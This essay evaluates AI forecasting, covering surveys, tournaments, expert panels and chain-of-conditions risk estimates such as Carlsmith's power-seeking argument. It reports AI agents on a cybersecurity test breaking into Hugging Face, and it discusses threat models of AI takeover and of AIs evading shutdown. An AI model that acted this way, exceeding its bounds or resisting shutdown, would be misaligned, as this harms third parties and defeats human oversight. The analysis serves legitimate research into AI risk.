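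Tadepalli also doubts the labour figures. In the model he uses, a team has to be about 49 times as large to match one that works seven times as fast, so even a 7x speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this amounts to a labour speed-up of only about 1.3x, and an overall acceleration of 1.10x to 1.12x.

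The OpenAI survey probably understates AI's contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful for research and the question was about another company's models. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. His two explanations together give about 1.4x (1.24 times 1.12), which would account for METR's result for all developers but not for its main estimate of 1.9x at Anthropic. But if experimental compute did grow well above trend, AI's part of the acceleration would be well below 1.7x, and the group would have kept the wrong runs.

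Google DeepMind's results are also hard to reconcile with a general acceleration. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Tadepalli adds that Google has largely caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, which would be surprising if AI-driven research were now decisive. But in an interview published at the end of November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements appear to conflict unless much changed within weeks or he was using a looser standard than the October report.

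Company data on everyday work contradict a different part of AI 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the scenario's time horizons with the length of tasks that AI completes in real use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was to be expected because real work is much messier than METR's test tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

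This suggests that time horizons are a poor guide to research speed. It does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because an AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks well. On the evidence of late 2026, AI 2027 forecast too slow an acceleration of research, at least at one company, and far too fast an increase in the length of real tasks that AIs can complete. A single pace multiplier can't express both errors.

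The group's boldest forecast is a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. For that to happen, automated AI researchers would have to produce it within months of their own arrival. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Sceptics of short timelines mostly doubt the step after that, because AIs may need data from other fields that faster research on algorithms can't supply. A larger estimate of Anthropic's acceleration gives them no reason to change their minds.

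## Tournaments, surveys and other forecasts made without conditions

The AI Futures Project publishes the model behind its forecast dates, so outsiders can look for the part that failed if a forecast is wrong. Most people who forecast AI give only a number. The best-known collection of such numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

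### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other dangers to humanity. They worked in teams and could win money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, where specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though they were paid to persuade one another. In the discussion below the announcement, participants blamed this on slow exchanges of written comments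 among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Dropout was also high, at 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for dates after 2030 the institute paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk, but that is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

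### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
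| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more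 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's good average accuracy across these questions therefore doesn't show that it suits AI, where it would have predicted that every benchmark stayed at its 2022 score.

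The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their views on long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest, so the accuracy scores don't help settle whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth.

Forecasts can also be accurate overall but biased in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as forecast, so those given a 30% chance occurred roughly 30% of the time, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

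### Assumptions in the written rationales

The scores show that the forecasters underestimated AI progress, and the teams' written rationales suggest some reasons. Sceptical teams argued that scaling up existing methods would not lead to AGI, that a fundamental breakthrough was needed, and that earlier bold predictions about AI had failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, later wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. Some of the arguments for a low risk were that governments would regulate AI successfully or that nobody would give it control of critical systems.

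These are background assumptions, and forecasters in the tournament didn't have to give a probability for any of them. A forecaster who thought regulation would work and one who thought AGI was a century away could both give 0.4%. If AGI then arrived much sooner, that would affect only the second forecaster's reasoning.

Compute is an exception, because the tournament asked about it directly. The institute put the superforecasters' median forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Bio Anchors, keeping Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and a slower fall in chip prices after 2025. Cotra had already underestimated the growth of effective compute, and the superforecasters expected even slower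 growth. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, and its training seems to have cost about $60 million.

Slow compute growth was not the main reason for their scepticism. Even with their inputs, Cotra's model gives transformative AI a chance of about 35% by 2070. When the institute asked them directly in a closing survey, their median was 3.75%, roughly a ninth of that. They may have doubted that enough compute would produce such an AI, or they may have found the survey's definition too demanding, since it required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year. The tournament never asked how much computation transformative AI would need, so its results don't show why their estimate was so much lower. An analyst can correct the compute inputs and rerun Cotra's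 model, but can't update the 3.75% this way because it didn't come from a formula.

The closing survey also asked about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, which makes it possible to test one popular explanation of the disagreement. Perhaps the superforecasters worried less only because they expected AGI later. Among those who answered, the medians were:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
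| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and extinction a 1% chance if that happened. Multiplying the two gives 0.13 percentage points, more than half of their total extinction estimate of 0.225%. This is approximate, because medians don't combine exactly and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore move to about 1%, still well below the experts' 6%. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' without assuming AGI by 2070 and six times with that assumption, so most of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be. The benchmark results of 2025 are relevant mainly to when AGI will arrive.

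One question in the next group to be scored is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on AI risk, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It mainly asks when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

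Respondents to the 2022 survey had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", though other writers usually quote these dates as unconditional forecasts. Suppose a researcher gives 50% by 2047 on that assumption, sees a 15% chance of a serious disruption, and would give only 20% if one occurred. Their unconditional forecast is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 46%. The correction is small, but the survey didn't collect the numbers needed to make it. The clause is also vague. A world war would clearly count as a disruption, but it's debatable whether a government ban on large training runs would.

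The median date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve years between 2022 and 2023. The dates alone don't show how much of the larger shift came from respondents changing their minds and how much came from a change in who answered. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, but the 2023 survey also had about four times as many respondents, drawn from six publication venues instead of two.

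The wording of the questions affects the answers too. AI Impacts also asks when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds like much the same milestone, but in 2016 researchers gave far later dates for it. Some respondents name a year for a given probability, and others a probability for a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person's answers give three points on a curve. Analysts have to choose how to draw a curve through those points and how to combine thousands of curves, so the published median depends partly on their choices.

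Members of the public are even more sensitive to the form of a question. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when they answered in percentages. With no change in real-world assumptions, it was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

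### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions the same AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. This makes it easier to see who changed their mind than it is in a yearly survey of different people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the experts' initial forecasts differed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04, and a forecast of 30% will have a score of 0.49.

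Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. His October 2026 review compares its forecasts, and his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
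| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd finds that, much as in the XPT, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

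Early results should be read with some caution, because forecasts that are too slow are proven wrong sooner than those that are too fast. If AI reaches a level in April that someone predicted for December, the error is visible in April, but a forecast that is too fast can't be proven wrong until its date arrives. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. But this difference in timing can't fully explain why the forecasts looked too slow, because the benchmark results were so far ahead of them, in some cases by a year.

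Todd's account of his mistakes is more useful than the score. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two. If the old trend leads to 20% on a benchmark and the new one to 40%, a forecast of 30% is sensible but will be ten points off whichever trend holds. If he had published a forecast for each trend, readers could have switched to the higher one once the faster trend was confirmed. He also misread benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. This was an error in his model, so knowing which trend would continue would not have fixed it.

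Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. He had assumed that skill at solving hard problems with known answers would not carry over so quickly to new mathematics. Without his notes, readers could not tell whether he chose 7% for that reason or because he expected computing power to run short.

*Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result from its expert panel as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario, and that the rest would choose a slower one, might consider rapid progress very unlikely. The blogger titotal criticised the presentation, and the institute corrected it.

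The eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition as AI that outperforms top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. The 22-year gap is partly due to differing opinions and partly due to the gap between replacing programmers at one company and outperforming leading experts in nearly every profession. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the same round asked which factors would enable or block AGI. It was also the first round to repeat a question from 2025, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking about both dates and obstacles makes it possible to check later whether people who change their dates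 have also changed their minds about an obstacle.

### Yearly surveys and self-graded predictions

Forecasts for a single year can be checked sooner and leave less time for surprises. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey on the indicators that matter most if AI is about to automate AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the 2025 round. Cotra took part and was too optimistic about benchmarks but too low on revenue, which doesn't fit the claim that every forecaster underestimated progress on every measure.

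The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Lee reports that of the ten it made in 2025, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. A prediction with several parts counts as a full success only if every part comes true. The predictions have no probabilities, so a reader can count the successes but can't tell whether a failed prediction was made confidently. An unconditional forecast can always be scored eventually if someone has written down what would count as success. The 2026 edition ends its list with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, which Lee argues will make the prediction hard to grade.

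### The revisions of November 2026

METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic led many forecasters to revise their dates within two weeks. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article connects the new forecasts with the prospect of a runaway loop in AI research, which is part of a model's structure rather than an input.

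Forecasters had already considered this possibility. LEAP's fourth round included questions about it, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed with an AI-driven explosion of capabilities in mind, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a survey of experts and superforecasters on whether AIs doing AI research would triple the pace of progress. The change in November was to the estimate of how far this had already gone.

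Davidson said he revised his forecast because he had underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research and how fast that help was growing. He concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, and approaching faster. He made only a moderate update on a separate question, whether progress would keep accelerating after automation even without more chips, and he remained unsure whether the speed-up came from better coding, better research skills or something else. If he had given only a new date for superintelligence, readers could not have distinguished these two updates.

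Other forecasters had changed their estimates earlier in the year, for different reasons. In Redwood Research's post on software tasks, the author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The chief evidence was that AIs could now complete very large programming projects if the results were easy to check. The author described the guesses as unstable.

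Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the pace of their internal work, so he asks what people had expected METR to find. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and he worried that some forecasters were now overreacting.

Earlier revisions give some support to the charge that forecasters revise too late. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier. In 2025 everyone who changed their date except Todd moved it later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who changed it moved it earlier. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who says 20% today and expects to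 say 30% next month should say 30% now. But forecasters who see the same surprising news will move together even if each reacts correctly, so a year of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that they were slow.

Many of the new dates are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz says his own dates would be later if companies or governments limited progress. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. If the companies paused and no takeover followed, a scorer who treated the warning as an unconditional forecast would give it a poor score, even if Christiano had been right about what would have happened without the pause.

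## Risk estimates built from a chain of conditions

A forecaster who thinks several things must all happen before a catastrophe can publish a probability for each of them, instead of only a total. The method is to split the outcome into steps, estimate each step's probability on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

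The product of the probabilities is an unconditional forecast that the outcome will happen by that route, while every factor after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. If a step comes true, the forecaster can update the product by dividing it by that step's old probability. If a step fails, the outcome can no longer happen by that route. Forecasters have used one well-known chain to argue that AI poses a serious risk to humanity, and another to argue that AI is very unlikely to transform the economy by 2043.

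### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070. He focused on what he calls APS systems, which would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

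| Step, given the ones above it | Probability | Total if this step alone becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
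| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith did not argue for the 65% on feasibility in the report, and invited readers to substitute their own figure. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. He gave only 40% to the step that safe versions would be much harder to build, because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and because ordinary testing should expose many problems. He thought careless developers would probably deploy dangerous systems anyway, but that smaller accidents might first prompt a response. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is also far short of humans losing all power.

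He treated the numbers as rough. With low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total from 5% to more than 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains the change. Dividing the original 5% by the 65% for feasibility gives about 8%, so his estimate implied that he would be 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once APS systems existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that he had been wrong.

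Fear is questionable evidence. Carlsmith concedes that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't expect more crashes just because they will be terrified on the plane. He trusts his future reaction to AI because his future self will know more, which is reasonable but hard for anyone else to check. His arithmetic is easier to check, and he could do it because he had broken the risk into a chain of conditions.

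His note gives a new total but no new numbers for the steps. Even if feasibility and incentives were certain, his original estimates for the other steps would give only 9.9%. To get above 10%, he must have become more pessimistic about a later step or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

The evidence to December 2026 is most relevant to the feasibility and incentives steps. AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and companies earn billions of dollars a year from AI agents. That makes the incentives close to certain, though a different kind of system could be more useful by the time APS systems are possible. Feasibility is less certain, since 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Treating both steps as certain therefore gives an upper limit on how far this evidence alone should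 raise the 2021 total. Carlsmith raised his own estimate before this evidence and for a different reason, and his note does not revise the feasibility step.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident is relevant to the middle of the chain because it suggests that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within bounds. But it happened during testing and caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. It was also the kind of smaller accident that Carlsmith hoped would prompt a response, so its effect on his 65% estimate for large-scale damage depends on what companies and governments do. Nothing so far directly tests the last two steps.

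### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used a longer chain of conditions to reach a much lower probability. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step by 2043, given the ones above it | Probability | Total if this step alone becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
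| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 0.67% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running an AI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.44% |
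| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.44% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.42% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. The step on running costs is the only one that would, by itself, raise the total clearly above 1% if it were certain. The total would be about 10% if the first three steps were all certain, and 38% if all five technical steps were.

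Progress since 2023 is most relevant to the algorithms step, and the rapid growth in chip sales is relevant to the production step. The evidence on running costs is less direct. More efficient training algorithms are a reason to expect cheaper AI work in general, but nobody knows what an hour of work would cost from a system that does not yet exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not appear to have published a revised chain.

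Critics attacked the chain as soon as it appeared. One commenter, whom Sanders answered, pointed out that the first five steps together have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, it will probably be just before the deadline. That would leave little time afterwards for a war or a pandemic to interfere. The objection is weaker if the first five numbers already assume a world without such disasters, because a war in 2030 could then still stop progress. Either way, it changes little, because removing all five derailment steps raises the total only to 1.1%.

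Paul Christiano's deeper objection was that AI able to automate research and development would radically shorten the wait for AGI. Such an AI would make several steps more likely at once, because it could work on better algorithms, cheaper computation and better robots. If it raised each of the five technical steps to 80% and left the derailment steps unchanged, the total would be 12%, about thirty times the original, even with no step certain. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is therefore more important for this chain than the "one step certain" column suggests, because it is evidence about how the steps' probabilities move together.

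Part of the dispute is over which milestone to forecast. A critic in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* thought AI would probably transform the world long before it learned as quickly as people do. If so, the 40% step for learning speed doesn't belong in a forecast of transformative AI, though it may belong in a forecast of AI that can do nearly everything people do.

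### Whether long chains push estimates down

Six steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. A forecaster who thinks of 80% as a confident answer can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in a post republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. One result can't show that the method is biased, but it illustrates how the error might arise.

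*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's first diagnosis, that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing picture of Trump, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after Trump had won the earlier stages.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. Without knowing the speed, a forecaster would give each step a 60% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 8%. The true chance that all five succeed is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. A correct chain would use 60% for the first step and then 75%, 84%, 88% and 89% for the others, because each success is further evidence that progress is fast.

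Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. In their replies to comments, they agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" and said that their forecast for chip production would be far below 46% if it did not assume success in the earlier steps. Their estimates were therefore conditional, but whether they raised the later ones enough remains in dispute.

Reluctance to sound overconfident makes the problem worse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That estimate required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of being nominated at the convention if he did. A forecaster who had learned to distrust 90% estimates might have refused to use the second figure and reached a lower overall estimate.

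There is some evidence of the bias among people who worked through Carlsmith's chain. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports probabilities from a group of superforecasters, collected by Good Judgment, the company that employs them. Their median probabilities for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median direct estimate of the total was 1%. Kokotajlo, who reviewed the 2021 report, gave steps that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. In both cases the overall estimate is higher than the product, as the objection predicts. The evidence is limited because multiplying a group's medians doesn't give its exact median for the total, and because most of the other reviewers gave totals that match their products, perhaps because they calculated them by multiplying.

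Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. If long chains lowered his estimates, merging steps should have raised them. Instead, his estimate for the last step, which covers roughly what the last three steps of the original did, fell from 25% to 20%. This is a weak test, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and admitted that he had grown used to the longer version.

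### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain also leaves out every route that skips one of its steps, so Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He guesses that such cases would add a percentage point or two.

Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought the omission much more serious. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires six conditions, with Soares's view that any one of several failures would be enough.

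Choosing whether to break catastrophe or survival into steps can reverse the answer. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 26%. It rises to 74% if survival instead requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways for something to happen can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many requirements can shrink it. A forecaster could check for both errors by also splitting survival into its own steps and comparing the two estimates. Carlsmith's appendix has a version phrased in terms of survival, but it keeps the original six steps and subtracts each probability from 100%, so it could not have produced a different answer.

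Multiplying probabilities also makes uncertainty harder to report. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that treating uncertainty formally makes low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of either 20% or 80%, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. The average probability of catastrophe is 1.6%, but the median is only 0.4%, because a few very risky combinations pull up the average. In most possible worlds, the risk is therefore below the average. The forecaster's probability of catastrophe is still 1.6%, however, and it would be higher if a high probability at one step made high probabilities at the others more likely.

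### What a single number would have hidden

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answered the multiple-stage objection by arguing that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it requires. If someone says "5%" without giving any steps, nobody can tell whether they overlooked a condition or counted one twice.

Splitting the estimate shows where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first half of his chain, with 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives and 58% for the difficulty of building safe versions. They were far more optimistic about the second half, with 25% for a trillion dollars of damage, 5% for permanent disempowerment and 40% for that being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the last of these largely an ethical question, on which forecasting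 skill is little help. He moved his overall estimate only modestly towards theirs, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on such distant questions was unproven.

As in the 2022 tournament, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous powerful AI would be. If the first three steps became certain, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.2% to only 0.5%, while Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5% to 25%. The same news about AI progress should therefore worry Carlsmith's side much more than the superforecasters. Changing the superforecasters' minds would take evidence that AI systems can do enormous damage and that people can't then regain control.

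## Conditional forecasts whose conditions were later tested

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the format an adversarial collaboration. Opponents show that they can describe each other's position fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's view.

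The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

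Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then used the law of total probability to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. A participant who answers "25% now, but 6% if this happens" has said in advance how they will revise their forecast, and others can later check whether they did.

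### How much an answer is worth

An event that would change a forecaster's mind completely is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. Value of information accounts for this by measuring how much a forecaster expects to learn from a question's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

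The calculation starts with the uncertainty that a probability p leaves:

uncertainty = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)

This is zero for a forecaster who is certain and highest at 50%. For Alice it is:

- 0.2173 before the answer, at 20%
- 0.2575 if the answer is yes, at 28%
- 0.1887 if the answer is no, at 15.7%
- 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128 on average after the answer

The question is therefore worth 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045, about 2.1% of Alice's uncertainty. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of her uncertainty.

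The project's best cruxes were only a few times better than this. The median concerned participant's most valuable question was worth about 5% as much as an oracle's answer, and the median skeptic's about 10%. Anyone with a very low estimate also can't expect it to change much. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later rise above 1%, because that possibility alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

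These were the most valuable questions with a 2030 deadline, with the probabilities of the group that valued them:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of catastrophe has halved | concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
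| METR or a similar group finds that AIs can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Most experts who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
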